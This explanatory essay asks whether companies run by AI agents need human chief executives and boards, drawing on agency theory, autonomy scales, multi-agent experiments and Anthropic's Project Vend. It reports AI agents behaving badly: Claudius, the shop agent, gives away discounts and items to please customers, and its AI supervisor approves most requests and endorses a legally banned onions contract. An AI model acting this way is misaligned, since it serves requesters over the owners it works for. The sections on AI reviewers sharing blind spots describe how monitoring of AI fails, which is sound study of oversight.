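# Whether AI systems need human chief executives and boards, and who controls an organisation that AI runs

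## What boards, chief executives and managers do

A company of any size normally has owners, a board of directors, a chief executive and layers of managers. The owners put up the money. The board appoints the chief executive, whom it can dismiss, and approves the largest decisions. The chief executive and the managers decide nearly everything else, such as what to make, whom to hire and how much stock to buy. AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools to take many steps towards a goal, have begun to do some of the work that managers oversee. *AI is the Strategy* (Bohnsack and de Wet, 2025) describes Swan AI, an Israeli start-up that has more than twenty AI agents in place of the usual departments. Its three founders aim to reach $30 million in annual recurring revenue without hiring anyone else. People disagree about how far up a company such systems can go, and whether the posts at the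 top still need people in them.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, thinks AI systems can rise to the top job. In October 2025 he told the economist Tyler Cowen that it would be "shame on me" if another big company got an AI chief executive before OpenAI did. Cowen took him to mean that AI would run parts of the company, perhaps the finance department, but Altman said he meant the whole company (Conversations with Tyler, *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, 2025). A few months later he told Forbes that he would never stand in the way of an AI system taking over OpenAI's leadership (Agarwal, *Sam Altman chalks up unusual succession plan for ChatGPT parent OpenAI*, 2026).

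A page of IBM training material from 1979 takes the opposite view. It states that a computer can never be held accountable and therefore "must never make a management decision". *A computer can never be held accountable* (Willison, 2025) reports that someone found the page among their father's work documents, that a flood later destroyed it, and that IBM's archives could not locate another copy. The page is therefore poor evidence of IBM's policy, but it is a concise statement of the idea that whoever makes a decision must be able to answer for it.

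Altman has since sounded closer to the IBM page. According to EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026), he told the New York Times on 18 November 2026 that handing control to AI would be a "terrible idea" and that people should keep setting the course for the future. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* adds that he objects to a gradual handover too. Perhaps he changed his mind, or perhaps he thinks an AI system could run a company while people still choose where it is going. Which reading is right depends on what running a company involves.

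### From owners to managers

The owners of a large listed company are its shareholders. There are often many thousands of them, and most know little about the business. *The Separation of Ownership and Control* (Marks, 1999) defines that separation as the situation in which shareholders have little or no direct control over management decisions. The usual explanation, which the paper gives, is that scattered shareholders find it hard to act together.

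According to Fama and Jensen's *Separation of Ownership and Control* (1983), shareholders generally keep the right to vote on board membership, the choice of auditor, mergers and new issues of stock. They leave other decisions to the board, which delegates most of them to the chief executive and managers but keeps the right to approve and monitor major policies and to hire, fire and set the pay of top managers. The law also places duties on directors personally. Authority therefore runs from owners to board to chief executive to managers, with the power at each step to remove the person below.

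Each link also carries a risk, because the person who acts for you may not serve your interests, and you cannot see all that they know and do. Economists call this the principal-agent problem. The principal delegates and the agent acts, and this use of "agent" is unrelated to AI agents. Adam Smith complained in 1776 that directors who manage other people's money would not watch over it as anxiously as partners watch over their own.

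Smith worried about laziness, and later writers raised other concerns. *The Invention of Corporate Governance* (Ma and Shleifer, 2025) groups these complaints into four kinds. Managers may put in too little effort. They may spend company money on comforts and prestige. They may expand the company beyond what serves the shareholders, because bigger companies bring them power and higher pay. They may also take company money for themselves, for instance by having the company buy goods at an inflated price from another firm that they own.

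The remedy depends on how the manager misuses company money. Suppose she owns 5% of the company. Each dollar it wastes on a grander office costs her five cents as a shareholder, so she gains only if the office gives her more than five cents' worth of pleasure. For perks and needless expansion, Ma and Shleifer put the manager's private benefit at a few cents on the dollar, so a modest shareholding or a bonus tied to profit does much to deter them. For theft the benefit is the full dollar, which no ordinary shareholding offsets. Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means, who in 1932 first systematically documented the separation of ownership from control, thought self-dealing was the main danger and therefore relied on the law. Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, had perks in mind and looked to incentives, boards, creditors and takeovers.

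All these remedies cost money. For Fama and Jensen, agency costs include what a company spends on writing contracts, monitoring people and securing their promises, and the output it loses because perfect enforcement would cost more than it saved. On this account, part of a board's work is an agency cost, which owners bear because they have to trust someone.

### One decision in four steps

Fama and Jensen's more lasting contribution was to take a decision apart. They divide it into four steps:

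1. Initiation: someone works out a proposal.
2. Ratification: someone chooses which proposals go ahead.
3. Implementation: someone carries out the approved proposal.
4. Monitoring: someone measures how well the decision-makers did, and rewards them accordingly.

Fama and Jensen call initiation and implementation "decision management" because the same people usually do both. They call ratification and monitoring "decision control".

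In an invented example, a toy retailer is preparing for Christmas. In June a buyer proposes ordering 40,000 robot dogs at £9 each, or £360,000 in total. She may spend only up to £50,000 on her own authority, so the proposal goes to the purchasing director, who looks at the forecast, asks what happens if the craze is over by November, and approves it. The buyer places the order and chases the supplier. In January the finance team reports that 31,000 sold and that £81,000 worth are still in a warehouse, and the purchasing director takes this into account when he sets the buyer's bonus. The buyer manages the decision in this example, and the purchasing director controls it with the finance team's help.

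His own proposals, such as the budget for the whole season, go up to the chief executive. Separation in Fama and Jensen's sense means that nobody has exclusive power both to manage and to control the same decision, though one person can still do both types of work. Auditors apply a small version of the rule when they recommend that whoever sends out the bills should not also receive or record the customers' payments.

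The buyer chooses the toys, rather than the purchasing director, because the buyer has knowledge that is hard to pass on, such as which supplier delivers late and which toy children in the shop actually pick up. Fama and Jensen call this specific information. In a big organisation it is scattered over many people, so it makes sense for them to make proposals and for somebody else to check them. In a corner toyshop, the owner has all of it. She picks the robot dog, approves her own idea and places the order. She doesn't need anyone to check her decision because she bears the loss if the toy doesn't sell.

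Fama and Jensen derive two predictions from this. If the people who manage decisions do not bear most of the gains and losses, someone else will control those decisions. If the same few people both manage and control decisions, ownership will mostly stay with them or with family and close associates who can monitor them. They support these predictions with a survey of how corporations, professional partnerships, mutual funds and insurers, and nonprofits are organised, and with an argument that badly organised ones lose out to cheaper rivals. The survey is broad but descriptive, and the argument can accommodate apparent exceptions. When a chief executive seems to dominate a company, Fama and Jensen allow that control may have broken down, in which case they expect the company to suffer. They suspect that more often the executive is just good at working with the controls.

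The four steps are useful here because either a person or an AI system could perform each one. An AI system could draft the robot dog order, approve it, place it, or check the results in January. If each step goes wholly to a person or wholly to an AI system, there are sixteen ways to divide up a single order. An AI system performs at least one step in fifteen of them, but only one involves no person.

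### Several jobs under one title

Decisions are not all that boards and executives are for. The functions that matter in what follows are these:

- Setting the purpose: what the company is for, and what it will not do to make money.
- Coordinating: making sure that the buyer, the warehouse and the marketing team all plan for the same 40,000 robot dogs.
- Approving: the purchasing director's signature, or the board's vote on a merger.
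- Monitoring: finding out what happened and how well people did.
- Correcting or replacing: cancelling the order, moving the buyer to another job, dismissing the chief executive.
- Answering to others: explaining the company's conduct to courts, regulators, lenders and customers, and taking the penalty if the explanation is not good enough.
- Owning the proceeds: receiving what is left after everyone else has been paid, or bearing the shortfall.

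Fama and Jensen's term for the people in the last of these roles is residual claimants. In a listed company they are the shareholders.

A chief executive takes part in nearly all seven. She shapes the purpose with the board, coordinates the departments, approves decisions referred to her, monitors and replaces her deputies, deals with the press and politicians, and usually holds some shares. Fama's *Agency Problems and the Theory of the Firm* similarly separates the two functions usually credited to the entrepreneur, managing and bearing risk, which different people can supply.

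Altman also narrowed his claim on stage with Cowen, from an AI chief executive to an AI decision-maker with a human handling the public role. Cowen had objected that the public role of a chief executive keeps growing in importance. Altman replied that he could stay on for that part, and that he had been thinking of AI making good decisions and working out what to do. He also expected people to go on trusting other people more than AI, even irrationally, so society and the staff might take much longer to get comfortable with the arrangement.

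"Does AI need a CEO?" combines several questions that can have different answers: whether a team of AI agents needs anything to coordinate it, whether a person must give any approval its plans need, who can replace it, whom the regulator calls, and who gets the money. Bohnsack and de Wet, who are enthusiastic about what they call autonomous business models, expect AI to handle pricing, stock, marketing and workflow from day to day, but they leave the high-level goals and constraints to owners and leaders.

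The IBM page treats two of the functions as one. Its premise is about answering to others and its conclusion is about deciding, so it needs a further premise, that whoever makes a decision must also answer for it. Companies don't work quite like that now. If the robot dog turns out to be a fire hazard, the chief executive will have to explain it, though she may never have heard of the toy. A defender of the page can say that this works only because she can find out what her buyer did and why. *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero, 2026), by researchers at the bank Santander's AI laboratory, describes how this could stop working when many AI components, each passing its own checks, together produce a result that no owner can explain or answer for. The paper proposes a way to govern such systems and tests parts of it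 in simulation, so it shows that the failure is possible but not how often it happens.

### Autonomy and capability

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) distinguishes an AI system's capability from its autonomy. Capability is how well the system performs, typically on benchmark tests. Autonomy is how far its developers designed it to operate without a user's involvement. A very capable system has low autonomy if it must consult someone before each action, and a rather weak one can have high autonomy if its job is simple and nobody supervises it. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions and benchmarks, also covers an earlier scale by Morris and colleagues, who link the two more closely and expect autonomy to increase as capability improves.

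Feng and colleagues grade autonomy by what is left for the user to do. The robot dog order can illustrate each level.

| Level | User's role | What the user does | At the toy retailer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Makes the plans and directs the work; the AI agent helps on request | The buyer plans the order and asks the AI agent for last year's sales |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares planning and work, and can take over at any time | The AI agent forecasts demand while the buyer negotiates with suppliers |
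| 3 | Consultant | Gives advice and preferences, and can pause the work or ask for changes | The AI agent plans the order and asks the buyer which toys look promising |
| 4 | Approver | Steps in when the AI agent is stuck or needs consent for a consequential action | The AI agent orders stock itself but needs a signature above £50,000 |
| 5 | Observer | Reads the logs and can use an emergency off-switch | The AI agent places every order and the buyer can only watch or shut it down |

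Feng and colleagues' level names describe the user's role, which is easy to forget because Morris and colleagues' scale uses "consultant" and "collaborator" for roles of the AI. Feng and colleagues count any person or AI system that makes the initial request as a user, so a level 4 system could get its approvals from another AI system.

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting companies' in-house AI agents by risk, adopts all five levels of the scale and calls for stricter governance at the higher ones. But a higher level does not always mean much more risk. Feng and colleagues compare an AI agent that can earn revenue entirely alone with one that first needs a single click of approval, and judge the risks to be similar because the click is so easy to give. They think the risks of level 5 may outweigh its benefits in most cases, but that there may be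 exceptions where the material is so complicated that a user would introduce errors, or where the system works in a closed environment and cannot affect the outside world.

Measuring the level is harder than defining it. Feng and colleagues suggest running an AI agent on a set of tasks with no help, then adding a little more user involvement each round until it passes, and assigning the level from the help it needed. This seems to make the level depend on capability, because a system that passes alone gets a 5 even if the company using it has set it up to ask permission for everything. The test measures how much autonomy a system can handle, which may be more than the company grants it.

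A human chief executive already works at something like level 4. She proposes major initiatives and carries them out once the board approves. The board can also dismiss her and choose a successor, a power that the five levels do not cover. An "AI chief executive" might therefore be a system that brings every merger to human directors for a vote or one that the directors can only watch and switch off, and Altman did not say which he meant by "the whole thing".

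## Why companies have managers and which reasons apply to AI agents

Managers are expensive, but companies employ them because they solve problems, four of which matter here. Negotiating with outsiders takes time and money, so it is often cheaper to employ someone and tell them what to do. No worker knows how to handle everything that comes up. Workers have interests of their own. They also get tired, fall ill and leave. An AI agent differs from an employee in all four respects, but only some of the differences make a manager less necessary.

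### Orders and contracts

Ronald Coase's *The Nature of the Firm* (1937) pointed out that employers direct work inside a company, whereas in economic theory prices move labour and materials to wherever they are worth most. A workman moves from department Y to department X because his employer orders him to, regardless of any change in relative prices. Coase argued that companies exist because markets cost money to use, since a buyer has to discover prices, negotiate a contract and enforce it. When that costs more than organising the work in-house, a company takes on employees.

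Suppose that the toy retailer needs a sales forecast every week. An outside analyst charges £400, and the retailer's staff spend another £150 worth of time finding the analyst, agreeing terms and checking the work, for a total of £550. A forecast made in-house costs £500, including a manager's time, so the retailer makes its own. If AI agents can do all three tasks for £10, the outside forecast costs only £410, and the retailer buys it instead. *The Headless Firm* (2026) predicts more generally that if AI agents make markets cheaper to use, the efficient size of a company may shrink. The paper also predicts that the shrinking will be uneven, because governance requirements and the cost of switching record-keeping systems keep parts of a business together.

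But AI agents also make it cheaper to organise work inside a company. If the cost of the in-house forecast falls to £380, the retailer keeps the work in-house. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) notes that economists of the 1930s, including Coase, thought coordination problems limited how large a company could grow, and that artificial agents can pass information to one another almost instantly. By that reasoning, companies might get bigger. In Coase's theory, whether they grow or shrink depends on which falls further, the cost of organising work inside a company or the cost of buying it on the market.

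*Structural Dissolution* (2026) makes a stronger claim, that the choice between company and market collapses once a computational system does the coordinating. This seems plausible within one company but much less so between two. The retailer's purchasing system and the toy maker's sales system may swap offers very quickly, but the two companies still want different prices. Suppose the toy maker has to build a mould that fits only this robot dog. Once the toy maker has paid for it, the retailer can demand a discount, because the mould is useless for anything else. Economists call this hold-up. *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) credits Oliver Williamson with showing that companies have reason to bring work in-house when contracts cannot deal with such hazards. Faster negotiation does not remove the hazard here, because the mould still has no other use. The same work adds that a company may have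 to defend its use of an AI system's output, so it matters who will vouch for the output as well as who can supply it most cheaply.

Coase's reason for having an employer therefore weakens where the main obstacle to using a market was the effort involved, but it still applies where the two sides could exploit each other. It does not require a human to give the orders.

### How many workers one manager can help

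Coase explains why workers have a boss, but not why companies have several layers of managers. *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production* (Garicano, 2000) explains the layers by differences in what people know. Production workers learn to deal with the most common or easiest problems, and specialised problem solvers deal with the exceptional ones. This makes sense when it is hard to match each problem with someone who knows the answer. Alfred Sloan described something similar at General Motors in 1924, writing that routine details never reached him and that he worked on exceptions.

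The model gives a formula for the span of control, which is the number of workers or AI agents that one supervisor can handle. Suppose each worker meets one problem per period and passes a share *q* of them up to the manager. Each question takes up a fraction *h* of the manager's period. One worker then uses *hq* of her time, and *n* workers use *nhq*. She has one period to give, so her team is as large as it can be when *nhq* = 1, which means that

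*n* = 1/(*hq*).

Suppose the period is an eight-hour day and *h* is 0.1, so each question takes the manager 48 minutes. If workers refer one problem in five to the manager (*q* = 0.2), the span is 1/(0.1 × 0.2), or 50 workers. If they refer one in twenty (*q* = 0.05), the span is 200. The manager answers ten questions a day in both cases.

AI agents could lower both numbers. A more capable agent needs help less often, which lowers *q*, and one that summarises its problem clearly takes less time to help, which lowers *h*. If each question took 24 minutes instead of 48, the span of 200 would become 400. However, the formula uses averages, and copies of one model may well get stuck on the same problem at the same time, in which case most will have to wait.

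It also assumes that workers recognise the problems they cannot solve. Suppose they can't solve 20% of their problems but notice only half of these. They then pass 10% of their problems to the manager, so she can take on 100 workers, who together produce ten wrong answers a day that she never hears about. A large span can mean that the workers are good or that they are overconfident.

### When the manager knows no more than the worker

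*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) adds AI agents to this model. Each person has a level of knowledge *z* between 0 and 1, the fraction of problems they can solve alone. The share passed up is then 1 − *z*, and the span condition becomes *h* × *n* × (1 − *z*) = 1. Every AI agent has the same knowledge, and companies can rent as many agents as the available computing power can run. A company has at most two layers: workers, who try the problems first, and "solvers", who help with those the workers can't solve.

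In this model, no company uses AI agents in both layers, because an AI solver can solve exactly the same problems as an AI worker. If knowledge is the only reason for a hierarchy, a company made up of identical AI agents doesn't need one.

A person can be useful as a supervisor of AI agents only by knowing more than they do. When a supervisor with knowledge *s* helps an AI agent with knowledge *z*, the agent's success rate rises from *z* to *s*. The agent costs *z* to rent, which is the value of what it would produce alone, so a supervisor of *n* agents earns *n* × (*s* − *z*). In one of Ide and Talamàs's illustrations, *h* is 0.5 and the AI agents solve 85% of problems, which gives a span of 1/(0.5 × 0.15), or about 13 agents. A supervisor who can solve 97% then earns 13.3 × 0.12, or 1.6 times the value of one solved problem. A supervisor who can solve only 85%, the same as the agents, earns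 nothing.

The effect on companies depends on how good the AI is and on whether it may work alone. Ide and Talamàs call AI "autonomous" if it can both do the work and give advice. When autonomous AI knows about as much as today's human workers, it takes over routine work. The most knowledgeable people supervise it, and some human workers become solvers, who answer questions that workers can't. When autonomous AI knows as much as today's solvers, it answers the least knowledgeable workers' questions, and some human solvers go back to routine work.

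In this model, companies have fewer ways to organise themselves if AI can only advise. They cannot put it in the bottom layer, where the work gets done, so they either use it to solve problems for human workers or leave it out. Total output is lower than with autonomous AI because some computing power stays idle. The least knowledgeable people do better, and the most knowledgeable do worse because they lose a cheap supply of routine labour. The restriction does not protect managers, because it still lets AI do the part of their work that consists of knowing the answer.

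These results depend on assumptions, some of them strong: everyone's knowledge is perfectly observable, nobody shirks, and the main analysis leaves out AI that can solve every problem. Ide and Talamàs also show that if a weaker AI system needs much less computing power, companies may use it alongside a stronger one. That would seem to bring back a knowledge hierarchy made up of AI systems, with weaker ones at the bottom and stronger ones answering their questions. As evidence, they cite data showing that after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, job advertisements fell for entry-level office jobs and rose for high-knowledge roles such as executive positions. The pattern fits an AI that does basic work under knowledgeable people, but other things could have caused it.

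### Conflicting interests, fatigue and turnover

In Garicano's model, workers pass their questions up honestly, but much of the rest of management theory concerns people who don't. *An Economy of AI Agents* traces the theory of organisations to the costs that come from human incentives and information. An AI agent doesn't benefit from a grander office or earn more by running a bigger department, so some of the complaints about managers that Ma and Shleifer catalogue have no obvious counterpart. An agent can still pursue something its owner did not intend, because of a careless instruction or a fault in training. A company needs to watch for that, though whether other AI systems can do the watching is a separate question.

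Conflict also arises when AI agents work for different owners. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) compares failures among AI agents that share a workspace with failures among AI agents that serve separate principals. Some failures can arise only with separate principals or private information. In other cases, whether the same behaviour counts as a failure depends on whom the agents serve. For example, the retailer's purchasing AI agent is bargaining well if it hides its highest acceptable price from the supplier's AI agent, but it is failing if it hides that price from the retailer's own finance AI agent. Common ownership ought to remove this kind of conflict more completely among AI agents than among employees, who keep their own interests and bank accounts after they join the same company.

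AI agents don't get tired the way people do, but a model can only take in a limited amount of text at once. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes a set-up in which the software cuts the record of earlier steps when it grows past that limit. An AI agent may therefore lose track of something it learned earlier in a long job, so someone or something has to keep notes.

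AI agents also don't resign, but a supplier can withdraw the model they run on. Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 3.7 in February 2026, so Kim and colleagues had to run two of their six sets of tests with eight models instead of nine. A company whose AI agents all ran on that model would have had to replace them all at once. A human workforce rarely turns over like that, and planning for it is a management job that hardly exists today.

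### A company made of copies

The technology podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks that being digital matters more for AI workers than being clever. In an essay on fully automated firms, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The wisdom of Dwarkesh* (2025), he complains that people who expect human-level AI still picture a very smart assistant that works around the clock. He says they overlook what a company could do with many such systems, which it could copy, distil (train a smaller model to imitate a larger one), merge (combine what several models have learned), scale and evolve very quickly. Patel imagines a company whose workers and managers are all AIs, and expects these advantages to help it grow, coordinate and improve.

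For example, the toy retailer's best buyer has ten years' experience with suppliers and customers. She can work in only one place at a time, can explain only part of what she knows, and will one day retire. If an AI agent had her skill, the retailer could run it in all 400 shops and give every shop each later improvement. *An Economy of AI Agents* similarly argues that a company can duplicate data and better algorithms across all its AI agents, and that this creates a natural tendency towards concentration if it makes each extra unit of output cheaper to produce.

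Patel's picture has several problems. Copying a model passes on what it learned in training, but each copy then encounters different events. The copy in Leeds may have a record of a collapsed shelf that the copy in Bristol lacks. A shared memory helps, but each copy still has to find the few entries relevant to its work. A single AI agent keeps everything in one record, whereas a team must compress its information into messages and loses some of it, which Kim and colleagues call a "coordination tax". A company of identical workers therefore still has what Fama and Jensen call specific information, the kind that is hard to pass on.

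Copies also make the same mistakes. Suppose 400 human buyers each misjudge demand by about 100 toys, some too high and some too low, independently of one another. Most of the errors cancel, and the typical error for the whole company is 100 × √400, or 2,000 toys. If 400 copies of one AI buyer all order 100 toys too many, the company has 40,000 toys left over. A company could reduce this risk by using several different models, but it would lose some of the uniformity that made copying attractive.

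*The Headless Firm* predicts the opposite outcome to Patel's, because it expects knowledge to go out of date faster, making a broad range of in-house skills more expensive to maintain. Both are forecasts, not evidence of what companies have done. Patel's is more convincing for skills that a model can learn once and use everywhere than for work that depends on what happened in one shop that morning.

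### How teams of AI agents perform

Kim and colleagues, most of them at Google, tested whether teams of AI agents do better than a single agent. They ran 260 combinations of model, team design and task, with the same tools and instructions and a matched computing budget. The models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In an independent team, each agent works alone and a program combines the results without comparing them. A centralised team has an orchestrator, an agent that divides up the task and checks the results. In a decentralised team, the agents debate until they agree. A hybrid team has an orchestrator and some direct discussion between agents.

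The results varied widely with the task. The table gives the average success rate of a single AI agent and the relative change for three of the team designs.

| Task | One AI agent | Independent | Centralised | Decentralised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% | +74.5% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% | +9.2% |
| Office tasks with many tools | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% | +5.6% |
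| Fixing software | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% | −5.4% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% | −41.5% |

Financial analysis is easy to divide among AI agents. One can read regulatory news while another goes through company filings and a third looks at operations, and the orchestrator then combines their findings. The Minecraft tasks don't divide this way. A single AI agent took three steps to craft a wall. It looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and made the wall. The centralised team assigned one AI agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, but looking up the recipe was instantaneous and everyone could already see the inventory, so only the third AI agent's work was necessary.

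Averaged over all the tasks and designs, teams did 0.3% worse than a single AI agent, mostly because large gains and large losses cancelled out. Kim and colleagues found that extra AI agents tend to hurt performance once a single one succeeds on more than about 45% of a task. That cut-off is rough, because they calculate it by dividing one estimated effect by another, and the first is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Their results also contain exceptions. The decentralised team improved on a single AI agent that already managed 62.9% of the office tasks. On a sixth set of tasks, which involved typing commands to a computer, a single AI agent managed only 34.4%, yet the centralised team did 19.2% worse.

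Kim and colleagues report that errors "amplify" 17.2 times in independent teams and 4.4 times in centralised ones. These figures estimate the extra computing work that coordination failures cause, not the number of mistakes. The difference in failure rates is far smaller. Independent teams failed on 63% of tasks on average and single AI agents on 53.4%, so independent teams failed about 1.2 times as often. Once Kim and colleagues accounted for other features of the teams, error amplification did not significantly predict performance. An orchestrator seems to help by catching mistakes before they reach the final answer, but these experiments don't show that going without one is catastrophic.

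Coordination also uses more tokens, the units of text that a model processes. Kim and colleagues estimate that teams used between 1.6 and 6.2 times as many tokens as a single AI agent for the same performance, with independent teams using the fewest and hybrid teams the most.

Kim and colleagues' statistical model explains a little over a third of the variation in performance on data that they held back from it. It is better at choosing between designs, and picks the best one in 87% of held-back cases, compared with 20% for random choice. The general pattern held when they added software and command-line tasks to the original four sets. On the original tasks, the harm from coordination overhead seemed to grow with the number of tools a task required, but this effect was no longer statistically significant with all six sets. The teams had at most four AI agents, so the experiments provide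 little evidence about a company that runs thousands. The newest models they describe testing in full, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from 2025, though they report that the same designs worked best with newer models.

Cemri and colleagues approached the subject from the other end in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), by collecting failures. As *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) recounts, their taxonomy organises 1,642 records of runs, from seven software frameworks for building teams of AI agents, into 14 kinds of failure. These fall into three categories:

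- System design: for example, an AI agent ignores the task or the role that its instructions gave it.
- Misalignment between AI agents: one withholds information, ignores what another has told it, or carries on when it should have asked for clarification.
- Verification: the team stops too early, or approves an answer that is wrong.

These are familiar complaints about badly managed human teams. *The Ineliminable Anchor* matches the categories to three places where a check could go: the instructions each AI agent receives, the handoffs between agents, and the standard for deciding that the work is finished. It also warns that checking every part separately cannot replace checking the whole.

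The list of failures is more reliable than any ranking of them by frequency. *Maat* (2026), which proposes fixed software checks for such teams, left out the frequency of individual failures because the figures had changed between revisions of the taxonomy. *MAESTRO* (2026) had several AI models judge why runs had failed, and found that they could disagree even when given the same answer and definitions.

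Cemri and colleagues concluded that better models would not be enough to stop teams of AI agents from failing. In a passage that *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes, they compare such a team to an organisation of sophisticated people that fails because its structure is flawed. This is compatible with the finding that a strong AI agent often does better alone. As models improve, fewer of today's tasks will need a team, but the tasks that still need one will be bigger, and a badly organised team will probably keep failing at them.

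*The Six Sigma Agent* proposes redundancy and consensus as the solution. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives a reason for caution. In one of its forecasting cases, AI agents criticised one another's views until a correct minority gave way to the majority. In another, agents worked in sequence, and the later ones produced a confident probability without checking that the earlier ones had found any real evidence. These single cases don't show how often such failures happen, but they support the idea that each design has characteristic ways of failing. They also suggest that a company could choose its design with the most likely failure in mind.

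Teams of AI agents often need coordination, but nothing in these experiments suggests that a person has to provide it. Where Kim and colleagues' teams had a coordinator, it was an AI agent, and ordinary software can check some of the handoffs. The toy retailer might reasonably have an orchestrator combine separate forecasts of demand, prices and shipping times, because these can be made at the same time. It should probably have a single AI agent place the order, because each step in that task depends on the one before.

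## AI agents supervising other AI agents

An AI agent that coordinates a team does not necessarily control it. The toy retailer's orchestrator can combine three forecasts without deciding whether the company should risk £360,000 on robot dogs. Approving the order and checking the result in January are both decision control. A human purchasing director is useful in this role because he knows things the buyer doesn't, has different habits, and can refuse. An AI agent's approval of another AI agent's work is less obviously useful, especially if both run on the same model.

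### An AI chief executive for a small shop

In early 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI safety, let an AI agent run a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The experiment, Project Vend, began with a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7. It chose the stock, set the prices and chatted with customers, most of them Anthropic employees, while people from Andon Labs filled the shelves.

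Claudius lost money. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them, and it did not accept an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online. An employee asked why it gave staff a 25% discount when they made up 99% of its customers. Claudius announced that it would drop discount codes, but was offering them again within days. Anthropic suspected that the model's training as a helpful assistant had made it too willing to agree to requests.

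Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase, with newer models (Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5) and an AI chief executive called Seymour Cash. On paper, Seymour Cash controlled the decisions that another agent, Claudius, managed. It had a tool for setting targets, such as selling 100 items in a week or making no sales at a loss, and Claudius had to report back in a shared chat channel. In one message, Seymour Cash stated that all financial decisions needed its approval and that no price could have a margin under 50%.

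After the change, discounts fell by about 80% and Claudius gave away half as many items. But Seymour Cash also tripled refunds and doubled store credits, each of which cost the shop the full price of an item. On a $10 item, a 20% discount loses $2 and a refund loses $10, so one extra refund cancels the saving from five avoided discounts. Anthropic published these changes without the totals, so it is unclear whether the shop gave customers more or less overall than before.

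Seymour Cash was an AI agent that supervised another agent, Claudius. It turned down over a hundred of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently and approved about eight times as many, or roughly 89% of the total. A high approval rate doesn't prove that a supervisor is useless, because a good employee mostly proposes good things, but Anthropic had brought in Seymour Cash partly to stop this sort of generosity. The two agents also sometimes chatted all night about "eternal transcendence".

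The shop made a steady weekly profit from October 2025, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*. Anthropic thinks this may have happened in spite of the AI chief executive, and gives more credit to procedures. Claudius now had to check prices and delivery dates with its research tools before quoting them. Prices went up and waits got longer, but the quotes were realistic. Claudius could also see what it had paid for each item, and could collect a customer's money before ordering.

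Anthropic also thinks a second new AI agent, Clothius, helped more than Seymour Cash did. Clothius made custom T-shirts, hats and stress balls, which left Claudius free to sell food and drinks. Clothius and Claudius had clearly separate jobs, whereas Seymour Cash second-guessed decisions that Claudius was already making. Approval by Seymour Cash added a second opinion from the same model, rather than outside information such as the supplier's actual price, which a price check provides.

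Project Vend was a case study, not a controlled test. Anthropic changed the models, tools and instructions over the same months, and its employees got tired of haggling. A later experiment, described in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), varied only the management. Groups of AI agents spent 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game. Some groups were told only to form teams, some were given prescribed roles, and some had one agent designated as chief executive, which gave the others their assignments. The instructions made little difference, and all the games were bad. A chief executive might matter more on a task that the models could do well.

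### When the supervisor makes the same mistakes

One Anthropic employee asked Claudius for a contract to buy a large amount of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Seymour Cash responded enthusiastically and proposed 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, with one side paying the other the difference if the market price moved. Neither AI agent identified a problem until another employee pointed out that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. Anthropic reports that Seymour Cash had many of the same blind spots as Claudius, and attributes this to the two agents using the same underlying model.

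The number of mistakes that get past an AI reviewer depends partly on whether it shares the habits that caused them. Suppose the toy retailer's AI buyer gets 100 orders wrong and a reviewer catches 90% of them, so ten get through. Then suppose that 80 of the 100 come from a habit that the reviewer shares, such as believing suppliers' delivery dates. The reviewer catches none of those and 90% of the other 20, so 82 get through. If the retailer tested the reviewer on mistakes that human buyers make, it might measure a 90% success rate in both cases.

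Copies of one model can behave very similarly. In an early version of the game experiment, Anthropic started 30 AI agents at the same time, and 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name. Anthropic expects AI agents in ordinary use to behave less uniformly, because they will have different histories and won't all be Claude models.

A company could try to avoid shared mistakes by using an AI reviewer from a different developer than the AI it reviews. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) offers some support for this. It measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong, and found that this happened substantially more often when the models shared a developer or base architecture. It also happened more often with more accurate models, so the problem may get worse as models improve.

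Research from September 2026 is less encouraging. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) studied AI judges, which are models that assess other models' output. Judges from different providers shared errors about as much as judges from the same provider did. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, a cheaper and faster kind of judge, and found that both kinds made mistakes on the same cases. The maker of one decision model had warned that it might read some wording too literally. Language models told to watch for this still repeated nearly all of its confident errors. The paper covers only two decision models and does not establish whether shared training, unwritten rating conventions or something else caused the overlap.

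These results may differ because a multiple-choice question has a fixed answer, whereas the judges were assessing quality, which is usually closer to what a supervisor does. If that explanation is right, approval of an order by three AI reviewers from three companies gives the toy retailer less reassurance than it might expect. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* proposes giving less weight to agreement among judges whose errors tend to coincide, although no fixed rule it tested worked best in both cases it examined.

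### Teams that behave worse than a single AI agent

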